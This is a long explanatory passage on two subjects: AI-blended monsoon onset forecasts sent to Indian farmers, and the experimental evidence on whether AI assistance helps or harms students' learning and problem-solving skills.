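Aitken and colleagues give the example of an area around 18° north. In the full historical distribution, the chance of onset in the week after June 26 is 9 percent. If the rains have not come by June 26, the chance rises to 42 percent. This implies that onset there comes after June 26 in roughly one year in five (0.09/0.42 ≈ 0.21).

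Colin Aitken, a researcher at the University of Chicago's Development Innovation Lab, designed this model and the method for blending it with the AI forecasts. The blend is a regression that gives the probability of onset in each of the next four weeks, or later:

log [P(week k) / P(after week 4)] = constant + Σ (weight × input)

The inputs for each week are the historical odds of onset, the wettest five days and driest ten days that each AI model predicts, and some products of these quantities. The team fitted the weights to the seasons from 2000 to 2024. To test the blend on a given year, they fitted it to all the other years.

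The products let the same rainfall forecast count for more or less depending on the date. A wet spell predicted for late June probably marks the true onset, so it raises the probability of onset a lot, while one predicted when early rains often fail raises it less. Historical data thus partly make up for the lack of a 45-day rainfall forecast, which no model can provide. The regression also corrects the AI models' overconfidence.

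One week ahead, the blend's Brier score was about 25 percent better than that of the fixed historical distribution and 15 percent better than that of evolving expectations. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted out to four weeks, or three weeks in a separate test on 1965 to 1978. These results may slightly overstate the blend's skill, because the AI models were trained on most of the years since 2000 and the team had picked them partly for doing well in the earlier comparison. Aitken and colleagues judge both effects small. The forecasts for 2025 are a cleaner test because the team published them as it produced them.

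### Putting probabilities into messages

The team sent farmers probabilities, rather than a date or an instruction to plant or wait, because the right decision depends on circumstances that a forecaster cannot see. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that early rains will fail. A farmer who plants now would earn an extra 10,000 rupees if the rains last and lose 15,000 if they don't, for an average gain of 2,500 rupees (0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 15,000). A neighbour who would have to borrow at high interest to replant might lose 30,000 if the rains fail, for an average loss of 2,000. The probability lets each farmer decide based on their own possible gains and losses, whereas a message that onset is "not expected" would give both the same advice.

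People can misread probabilities, and how well they understand them depends on the wording. Precision Development, a nonprofit that advises small farmers by phone, designed the forecast messages and tested them with farmers. The agriculture ministry made the final decision to send them and delivered them as weekly texts through m-Kisan, its existing messaging system. The texts went out in 13 languages, according to Marcou. The state government of Odisha reached nearly a million more people with voice messages.

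### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

The 2025 monsoon reached Kerala on May 24, eight days early, so many people expected early rain further north. By May 29 the advance had stalled, and it did not resume for more than two weeks. Using data from May 20, AIFS and NeuralGCM had forecast both the early burst and the long dry spell over central India.

Averaged over all the forecasts that the researchers ran for that season, the results were more mixed. Masiwal and colleagues report these scores for each model on its own in the core monsoon zone:

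| Forecast range and measure | Historical average | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 days: average error | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| 1–15 days: false alarms | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 1–15 days: missed onsets | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| 16–30 days: average error | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| 16–30 days: false alarms | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| 16–30 days: missed onsets | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

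Up to 15 days ahead, both models were far better than the historical average. Beyond that, AIFS was worse than the average on every measure, and NeuralGCM was better on two of the three. The models could apparently predict the broad pause weeks ahead more reliably than the date of onset in each place. The blended forecasts that farmers received were about 20 percent better than the fixed historical distribution. Aitken and colleagues point out that the blend was about as accurate as in a normal year, and that its advantage was large because the historical baseline was so inaccurate.

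Forecasts went to 28 areas, each about 200 km wide, but some messages came too late. In seven areas, the rains had begun, by the team's definition of onset, before the first message went out. Five more areas received a message one to three days after onset. This happened because the ministry kept sending forecasts until the Meteorological Department declared the monsoon's arrival, and the department defines onset differently from the team. Aitken and colleagues left the late messages out of their scores.

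The accuracy of the 2025 messages is more certain than their benefit to farmers. Kremer estimated that such programmes probably bring farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. The university's announcement quotes a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who prepared earlier and switched to more lucrative crops. Surveys were planned to find out how many others read and acted on the messages.

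In 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own local onset forecast. Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* (2026) describes a system that gives weekly probabilities up to four weeks ahead for 3,196 blocks, which are subdivisions of districts. It combines AI with physics-based models and has an error margin of about four days, according to the minister quoted in Mukherjee's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). The design closely resembles the 2025 blend, and Aitken and colleagues thank two of the senior officials involved in the launch for earlier discussions. It is unclear how much of the 2025 method the department adopted.

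*When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that on May 15 the department forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by May 26. It arrived about five days after the forecast's four-day margin had passed, according to *Monsoon* (2026), a Deccan Chronicle editorial. By late June, India had received 43 percent less rain than normal, according to Srivastava's *43% Less Rain* (2026). The missed date was for Kerala alone, so it does not show how accurate the new block-level forecasts were. Judging those would require comparing them with local rain gauges, as Boos's team did for 2025.

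### What farmers did with a forecast in Telangana

The best evidence that onset forecasts change what farmers do comes from an earlier experiment that Jina helped to run in the southern state of Telangana. It used a forecast from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, issued about 40 days before onset, rather than the AI blend. According to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, the researchers randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups. They gave the forecast to 497 households in 100 villages, offered insurance to 248 households in 50 villages, and provided neither to 495 households in the other 100 villages.

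The forecast predicted that the monsoon would start between June 11 and 19, followed by a dry spell until June 29 and then continuous rain. This was an average year, so the same forecast was good news for farmers who had expected a late monsoon and bad news for those who had expected an early one. The researchers had asked farmers about their expectations beforehand, so they could compare farmers with similar expectations across the groups.

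Farmers who received the forecast had expectations 26 percent closer to the actual onset date than those of farmers without it. Recipients who had expected a late monsoon cultivated 21 percent more land and were 36 percent more likely to grow a cash crop, while those who had expected an early monsoon cultivated 22 percent less land. Farmers whose expectations already matched the forecast changed little. Insurance, by contrast, encouraged overly optimistic farmers to invest more, although an accurate forecast would have led them to invest less.

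The effects on income are less clear, because floods hit many of the villages in early July. Food consumption per person rose by 7 percent and a combined index of welfare improved slightly, but both results were only just statistically significant.

Marcou overstates the trial's result by describing it as an average 22 percent increase in productivity. An earlier summary, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025), reports a 22 percent rise in production only among farmers who had expected a late monsoon. Output fell by 27 percent among those who had expected an early one, though many of them earned more from other businesses.

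The trial supports the idea behind the 2025 programme, but its results may not fully apply there. Researchers backed by a respected agricultural institute visited the Telangana households, whereas the ministry sent texts to millions of people who may not have read or trusted them.

### The choices the AI models did not make

Boos told Marcou that the economists were the project's "secret sauce" because they had asked farmers what kind of information they could use. Several of the decisions that followed affected the results as much as the choice of AI model did.

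Masiwal and colleagues also tested the models on a definition of onset based on large-scale winds. By that definition, most models beat the historical average by three to four days at up to 15 days ahead, and most still had skill at 16 to 30 days. The wind definition would have made the AI look better, but farmers plant according to the rain on their own fields.

Whether the AI forecasts were good enough to send depended on the baseline. NeuralGCM outperformed the fixed historical average, but at longer range it did worse than evolving expectations on some measures, even after the team had corrected its overconfidence. Aitken and colleagues concluded that beyond one week, forecasts from the AI models alone did not improve on what farmers could already work out and should not be sent.

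The team used a regression instead of the usual remedy of averaging the models' probabilities. Over 2000 to 2024, the regression beat every weighted average of them, including one whose weights the team had chosen in hindsight to maximize its performance. For the 1965 to 1978 seasons, it did better on two of three measures.

The team also had to decide how to judge whether a forecast was useful. Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's yields or profits can mislead. If a forecast correctly gives an 80 percent chance of a flood and no flood comes, a trial that year records the cost of precautions but not the losses they might have prevented. The team therefore proposes counting how many farmers change a decision. This test works only if farmers understand the forecast and its probabilities are accurate, since a misleading forecast would change decisions too.

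In each case the researchers had to set up a problem without being given a method, and then check whether the answer was good. Boos's warning concerns those skills, although the connection is an inference, and he is not on record as having made it.

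## How problem-solving skill forms and how AI help can interfere

To solve a scientific problem, students have to recall the relevant facts, choose a simplified picture of the situation, notice mistakes and judge whether the answer is plausible. They build these abilities by using them, so the effect of AI help depends on which ones they still use. A standard exercise from introductory climate courses shows when each is needed.

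### The Earth without a greenhouse effect

The exercise is to calculate how warm the Earth would be if its atmosphere trapped no heat. The student first needs a picture simple enough to calculate with, such as a ball that absorbs sunlight and gives off heat. The ball's temperature is steady when the ball loses energy as fast as it gains it.

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a square metre facing the Sun receives S = 1361 watts. The Earth reflects a fraction a = 0.3 of this and absorbs the rest. A ball of radius R casts a circular shadow, so it intercepts only as much sunlight as a flat disc of area πR²:

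Energy absorbed per second = S(1 − a) × πR²

A square metre of surface at temperature T gives off about σT⁴ watts, where σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²/K⁴. T is in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero, so 0°C is about 273 K. Heat leaves the night side as well as the day side, and the whole sphere has an area of 4πR²:

Energy given off per second = σT⁴ × 4πR²

Setting the two equal cancels πR² and leaves:

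T = [S(1 − a) / (4σ)]^(1/4) = [1361 × 0.7 / (4 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)]^(1/4) ≈ 255 K

This is −18°C. The Earth's actual average surface temperature is about 288 K, or 15°C, and the greenhouse effect accounts for the difference.

A student who forgets that the whole sphere gives off heat will omit the 4 and get 360 K, or 87°C. Someone who has practised such problems sees that this is wrong, because removing the greenhouse effect should make the Earth colder than 288 K. They can also narrow down the mistake. Temperature depends on the fourth root of energy, so getting 360 K when the answer should be below 288 K means the energy is too high by a factor of at least (360/288)⁴, or about 2.4. Forgetting the reflected sunlight would explain only a factor of 1.4, so the mistake is probably in the geometry.

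A plausibility check does not catch every mistake. A student who remembers the 4 but ignores reflection gets 278 K, or 5°C, which is colder than today and looks reasonable. The student has to go back over the steps to find the mistake.

Suppose one student solves the problem alone. Another gets stuck on the heat given off and asks a language model for a hint, which comes as a question: does the Earth give off heat from the same area that catches the sunlight? A third copies the model's solution. They practise different things:

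| Step | Solves it alone | Asks for one hint | Copies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify the problem | Decides to balance energy gained and lost | Does the same | Sees the balance already written down |
| Energy absorbed | Recalls reflection and works out that the area is a disc | Does the same | Sees the expression |
| Energy given off | Recalls the law and notices that the area is now a sphere | Recalls the law and works out the area after a prompt | Sees a 4 in the formula |
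| Solve for T | Rearranges and calculates | Does the same | Practises nothing |
| Check the answer | Compares 255 K with 288 K and looks for errors | Does the same, unless the model has already confirmed the answer | Trusts the model |

With the single hint, the student still does everything except notice that the area has changed. A student who asks for a hint at every step ends up much closer to copying.

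The step that the hint reveals may still be the hardest part of the exercise. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (Koedinger and Aleven, 2021) describes how researchers used records from maths tutoring software to identify "hidden skills", steps that novices find difficult and experts perform without noticing. One was splitting an irregular shape into familiar ones before calculating its area. Students learned more from a version of the software that taught this step explicitly. Choosing a disc for the sunlight and a sphere for the heat may be a similar step, because experts do it without thinking and it appears in a finished solution only as the number 4.

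### Performance during practice and lasting learning

All three students can hand in the right answer, so their homework marks would not show the difference. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reviewed decades of experiments on this problem and found that conditions that improve performance can harm learning, and vice versa. They define performance as what an instructor can observe during or just after practice, and learning as relatively permanent changes that let someone remember a skill later and use it in new situations.

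In one experiment, people practised following a target with a joystick. Another person physically guided the movements of some of them, and this group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group did better, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched.

A similar reversal occurs with reading. Students who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than students who read it once and then tried to write down what they remembered. After two days and again after a week, the students who had tested themselves recalled more, although nobody had corrected their answers. In training for a simulated chemical plant, people who practised on more varied faults made more errors during practice but later solved more new problems.

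Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork explain such results by distinguishing how easily someone can recall something now from how firmly it is embedded in memory. In their theory, practice embeds a memory less when the person can already recall it easily. Rereading a page just after finishing it therefore adds little, while recalling it after some forgetting adds more. If the theory is right, a student with an AI model's solution on the screen gains little from it, because the student doesn't have to recall anything.

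Most of these experiments used word lists, short texts or physical movements, but physics problems demand more than memory. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where the benefit is more modest. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a small to medium benefit from spreading maths practice over several sessions instead of doing it all in one.

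The difference between performing well with AI and learning also affects how to read research on AI in education. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticise a meta-analysis that set out to measure learning. It covered 69 studies and reported a large average benefit in academic performance (0.7 standard deviations). They argue that much of that benefit probably reflects how well students did the task with AI.

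### Cognitive offloading

People handed mental work to tools long before language models existed. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Their examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder.

In the experiments reported in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, offloading improved people's immediate performance but left them with poorer memory of the information they had offloaded. Telling people to expect a test made up for some of the loss.

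In those experiments, offloading freed mental capacity, but this helped people form memories only when they were trying to learn. That bears on the common defence that AI frees students to think about more important things. A student who uses a calculator for the fourth root to concentrate on the geometry probably loses little and may benefit, but one who has AI do the geometry to finish sooner misses most of what the exercise teaches.

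Students can also leave the checking to AI. Yan and colleagues describe a randomised study of essay writing in which students had the AI review the task criteria and assess their drafts instead of reflecting on the work themselves. Similarly, in the climate problem, a student who asks the model whether 360 K is right gets a correct verdict but doesn't practise checking the answer.

People also offload mental work when they don't need to. *Get the unbalance right* summarises research in which people used reminders more than necessary, and used them more if they had been allowed to before. People with less confidence in their own performance also seemed more inclined to offload. If students behave the same way with AI, those who most need practice may be the most likely to skip it.

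### Whether struggling first helps

Even if students lose something by handing their work to AI, struggling without help may not be the best way to learn. Researchers disagree about this, and much of their disagreement is over whether students should try a new kind of problem before or after someone explains it.

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, argues that students should attempt a problem before they are taught how to solve it, a method he calls productive failure. Students try a problem that they almost certainly cannot solve, and a teacher then explains the standard solution by comparing it with theirs. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) gives an example with 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore who had not yet learned about standard deviation. Some students spent 40 minutes trying to invent a formula to show which of three footballers scored most consistently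 over 20 years. All three had the same average and the same range, so those measures could not distinguish them. The students produced about six solutions per group, none of them correct, and then had the lesson. The others had the lesson first and then solved the same problem.

On a test the next day, both groups calculated standard deviations equally well. The students who had failed first were better at explaining why the formula has its form and at applying the idea to a topic they hadn't been taught. Kapur and Roll argue that a failed attempt shows students what a solution has to achieve. Someone who has tried to balance the Earth's energy using a single area for both absorbed sunlight and emitted heat may likewise better understand why the equation has a factor of 4.

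The study did not randomly assign students to the groups, and a test the next day is weak evidence of lasting learning. But Kapur and Roll also report a meta-analysis of 166 comparisons involving more than 12,000 people. Attempting the problem first improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

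Cognitive load researchers expect the opposite order to work better for difficult material. Working memory can handle about four new items at once, so they judge difficulty by how many items a learner has to consider together. Learning the names of ten forest animals is tedious, but a student can learn each one separately. To work out what happens to hawks when slugs decline, a beginner has to keep in mind both that thrushes eat slugs and that hawks eat thrushes. An ecologist already knows the food chain and can treat it as one item.

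On this view, a beginner who struggles with a complicated problem uses up working memory searching for a method and remembers little afterwards. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, tested this with Australian pupils aged about ten, who had to compare the energy efficiency of light bulbs. By the researchers' count, a solution involved eight interacting items. The researchers randomly assigned 64 pupils to have the lesson either before or after trying the problems. Pupils taught first did better on similar problems, but the groups did equally well on problems that applied the idea in a new way. In a second experiment, with 71 pupils and an extra step in the problems, pupils taught first did better on both kinds of problem.

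The energy-balance problem is in the same range, because a beginner has to relate the incoming sunlight, the reflected fraction, two different areas, the law for emitted heat, the balance and the fourth root.

There is also good evidence that studying complete solutions, which researchers call worked examples, helps people learn. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. A beginner who carefully studies a language model's solution could therefore learn more than a classmate who works for an hour without making progress.

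John Sweller, who developed cognitive load theory, raises a further objection to the productive failure results. He argues in Ollie Lovell's *Productive Failure* that experiments which change only one thing at a time give different results from some of those reported. Ashman and colleagues make the same point in more detail, noting that in some studies the two groups also had different teachers or did different tasks. In the cleanest comparisons they cite, all students studied the same example and solved the same problem, and those who started with the example always did better.

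The two sides' experiments conflict less than their theories do. Ashman tested primary school pupils, and Kapur and Roll report that productive failure works better from secondary school onwards. Kapur also designs his tasks so that students can make progress with what they already know, which often takes two or three rounds of revision. Ordinary homework is rarely designed this carefully, so some of the struggle that AI removes was probably not productive.

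Kapur and Roll recommend the method for learning particular concepts. They acknowledge that the evidence for it is weaker for general skills that apply across subjects, which matters for Boos's warning about problem-solving skills. A student who invents a measure of consistency may understand standard deviation better without getting better at solving unfamiliar problems.

Neither side's results support copying, because every student in the Singapore study and in both of Ashman's experiments solved problems and was given an explanation.

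### What would decide between the two accounts

Learning scientists call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. Giving students information prevents errors but may reduce learning, while withholding it leaves them to struggle. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* suggests that the best amount of help depends on the goal and on what the student already knows. *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (2026) applies the dilemma to language models.

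The clearest evidence concerns students' prior knowledge. According to The eLearning Coach, a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 5,924 participants confirmed that help that benefits novices can hold back more advanced learners. Helping novices made more difference than withholding help from experts. A first-year student who has never seen an energy balance might therefore do best to read a full explanation and then solve a similar problem alone. A student who has already solved several should try the next one before asking for help.

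The timing of AI help also matters, because a student who reads the solution first can no longer find out what they would have tried. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) found that students understood texts better on a later unassisted test if software had controlled when they could use AI than if they could use it throughout.

Who does the thinking also matters, though more mental effort is not always better. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when students were also prompted to explain the steps to themselves. Students' effort has to go into what they need to learn. Koedinger and Aleven conclude that effective learning takes repeated practice on varied, well-chosen tasks, with feedback that explains errors and instruction when the student needs it. A language model could supply much of that, but the student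 still has to do the practice.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning beginners and more advanced students to read an AI solution before trying the problem, after trying it, or instead of trying it. Weeks later, all of them would try a new problem without AI, such as calculating how warm the Earth would be at twice its distance from the Sun, again without a greenhouse effect. Sunlight would fall to a quarter, so the temperature would fall by a factor of the fourth root of 4, from 255 K to about 180 K. This takes only a few lines, but students need to understand the formula rather than just remember 255 K.

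### Why students misjudge their own learning

Students usually decide for themselves when to ask an AI for help, so they need to know when they have understood something. Soderstrom and Bjork found that people are poor at this. In one survey, 93 percent of undergraduates thought that studying in one block works better than spreading study out, although hundreds of experiments have found the opposite. In another, 84 percent listed rereading among their preferred ways to study, and only 11 percent mentioned testing themselves.

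People can make this mistake even after trying both ways of studying. In one experiment, people learned to recognise painters' styles by viewing some painters' works in blocks, one painter at a time, and other painters' works mixed together. They were better at identifying new paintings by the painters whose works had been mixed. When the researchers asked them afterwards which schedule had helped more, most chose the blocks.

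The likely cause is that people treat ease as a sign of learning. In an experiment with general-knowledge questions, people expected to remember the answers that came fastest, but later they recalled more of the answers that had taken longer. People also tend to assume they will still be able to recall later what they can recall now. When researchers asked separate groups to predict how many word pairs they would remember immediately, after a day or after a week, the groups gave similar predictions, but actual recall fell steeply with longer delays.

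A clear AI explanation is easy to follow, so it could well produce the same illusion. A student who reads that heat leaves from the whole sphere will probably agree at once and feel that they would have thought of it. Recognising a correct step is much easier than producing it, and the student can't tell from reading the explanation whether they could have produced the step themselves. They would find out by closing the solution and trying the problem again the next day.

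## What experiments show when students use AI and then work alone

To test whether AI help leaves students less able to work alone, researchers have to decide at random who gets the AI, because students who choose to use it may differ from those who don't, and then give everyone the same test without it. Researchers have run more than a dozen such experiments since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The AI users did worse on the test in some experiments and better in others, and several found no clear difference.

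### High-school mathematics in Turkey

In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved an example on the board. The students then worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam, in which every problem closely resembled one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

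Only the practice period differed between classes. The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups:

- The control group had textbooks and notes, and no laptops.
- The plain chatbot group had GPT-4 in a window much like ChatGPT's, with instructions to help the student solve the problem.
- The guided tutor group had the same model with longer instructions. These contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers, and told the model to give hints without revealing the full answer.

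The average marks out of 100, after adjusting for differences such as students' previous grades, were as follows:

| Group | Assisted practice | Unassisted exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48 percent but lowered exam marks by 17 percent. The exam loss was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The margin of error runs from about 1 to 10 marks, so these students fairly clearly did worse, but the size of the loss is much less certain. The guided tutor more than doubled practice marks, yet its students did no better on the exam than students who had only their books.

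The plain chatbot could have done harm by teaching students wrong methods or by letting them avoid thinking. The first was a real possibility, because GPT-4 was often wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that when the researchers sent GPT-4 the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time.

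Bastani and colleagues then checked whether students did especially badly on exam problems matching those the chatbot had got wrong. The chatbot's logical errors lowered practice marks but had no measurable further effect on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic slips lowered practice marks about as much as logical errors, although students following the working should have caught more of the slips. Both results suggest students were copying answers without reading them closely. Students with the guided tutor sent more messages and, over the four sessions, increasingly tried their own answers first.

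The students did not notice the effect on their learning. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the guided tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

The experiment is limited evidence for Boos's warning. It took place at one school, and students took the exam right after practicing. The exam problems were also variations on ones they had just seen, so the exam mostly tested whether they had learned a method, rather than whether they could find one.

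### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 people who could already program, mostly professional or freelance developers, as they learned to use Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps a Python program do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, on reading code that used it and on finding mistakes in such code.

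The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper gives 17 percent, and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50 and 67 percent. The effect is large, at 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 52 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was small because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. But everyone with AI completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

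The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to find mistakes. If so, the result matters for science as well as software, since someone who uses AI to write an analysis still has to notice when the analysis is wrong.

The researchers also watched recordings of people's screens and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

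| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
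| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the average person without AI, and took no longer. The best result comes from just two people. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able people who would have scored well anyway.

Two features of the design limit how far the result applies to students. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could, which encourages people to let the AI do the work. The quiz came immediately after the task, so it is unclear how much either group remembered a week later.

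In the first pilot study for this experiment, 35 percent of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, which is a problem for online research in general. After stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. For the main study, the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens.

### Giving up sooner

People who have just used AI may also try less hard without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on this with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. The sidebar disappeared without warning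 for the last three. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

On those last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. But part of this gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do fractions, but such people in the AI group could pass by copying. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group.

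In the second experiment, with 667 new people, the researchers tested everyone on fractions before introducing the AI and used that score to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with solutions to the opening problems, and removed it when the AI group lost the AI. After that, the AI group solved 71 percent of the problems and the comparison group 77 percent, a gap of 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment. The AI group skipped 10 percent of problems and the comparison group 7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The AI group answered 76 percent correctly and skipped 8 percent, while the comparison group answered 89 percent correctly and skipped 1 percent.

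As a rough estimate from these figures, giving up would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest comes from wrong answers.

A simple explanation for the difference between the groups is that the comparison group had just had ten minutes of practice and the AI group had not. Ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest two further causes. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. People who never work unaided also don't find out what they are capable of.

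Results again varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61 percent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the comparison group's 77 percent, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89 percent. Ignoring a chatbot cannot make people better at fractions than those who never had one, so the people who ignored it were probably more skilled or motivated from the start, in ways that the three easy opening problems did not detect. Similar differences could also have affected the other groups' results.

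The researchers tested participants immediately after removing the AI, and they acknowledge that the effect may fade within hours. They also relied on asking participants not to use other help, which did not work well in Shen and Tamkin's pilots. Participants had no grade or bonus at stake, so students facing an exam might not give up as easily.

### The MIT essay study

In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity in the brains of 54 people while they wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, reports that ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. The researchers called this "cognitive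 debt".

Weaker connectivity during the task does not by itself show that anyone lost an ability, since it would be expected if ChatGPT was doing some of the writing. The final session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without it, is more relevant. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that they remained less engaged, but only 18 people took part in that session.

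Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They also doubt that other researchers could reproduce the analyses from what the paper discloses. The finding about recall is plausible, because people remember less of what they hand over to a tool, but the study adds little to the evidence on whether students lose skills.

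### Experiments in which AI helped or made no difference

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from using AI. In spring 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (carbon capture, gene editing or blockchain) and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI and had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, already open on their computers. The others could use the web but no AI. Everyone then took a short test without help, and about a week later they took a longer test and wrote a second essay, also without help.

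Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test and 5.1 points higher on the second. Both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Some of the first gain may be due to cheating, since the AI group broke the rules of that test more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most a third of that gain. Given the margin of error, the second gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.5 standard deviations.

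The gains also varied among students. Those in the bottom quarter by grades or admission scores gained almost nothing on the first test. A week later, students who mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things did better than the group without AI by 0.29 standard deviations. Those who mostly had it write for them did better by 0.19, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The Middlebury students who had been allowed AI guessed that it had raised their scores by about 4 points, which was close to the true figure. Those without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25 points, about five times the true figure. The Turkish students also misjudged the chatbots' effect on them.

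*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) reports a similar laboratory experiment with 572 students. One group studied a new topic by browsing the web, another could use AI freely, and a third used AI with guidance. Access to AI while studying made no difference on average to scores on an exam taken without it. Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions. Those who pasted the questions into the chatbot got through more than other students with AI but did worse on the exam.

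There is less evidence from physics and programming courses. Contractor and Reyes summarise two randomised experiments that tested five weeks of AI feedback on homework with 349 tenth-grade physics students at a Chinese high school. Students who received the feedback scored 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations higher on the final exam than those who did not, differences small enough to be chance. In a 2026 programming trial by Bassner and colleagues with 275 people, users of ChatGPT and of an AI tutor called Iris both scored slightly below the comparison group on an unassisted test. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, the teacher rojasc compared class sections with and without AI over a semester and found nearly equal exam scores, but with 57 students the comparison could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

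Few experiments have tested people again after a delay, and their results conflict. Contractor and Reyes cite two other experiments, one on writing cover letters and one on modifying computer code, in which people who had learned with AI did 0.41 standard deviations better a day or a week later. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed a lasting loss.

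### The meta-analyses that report large benefits

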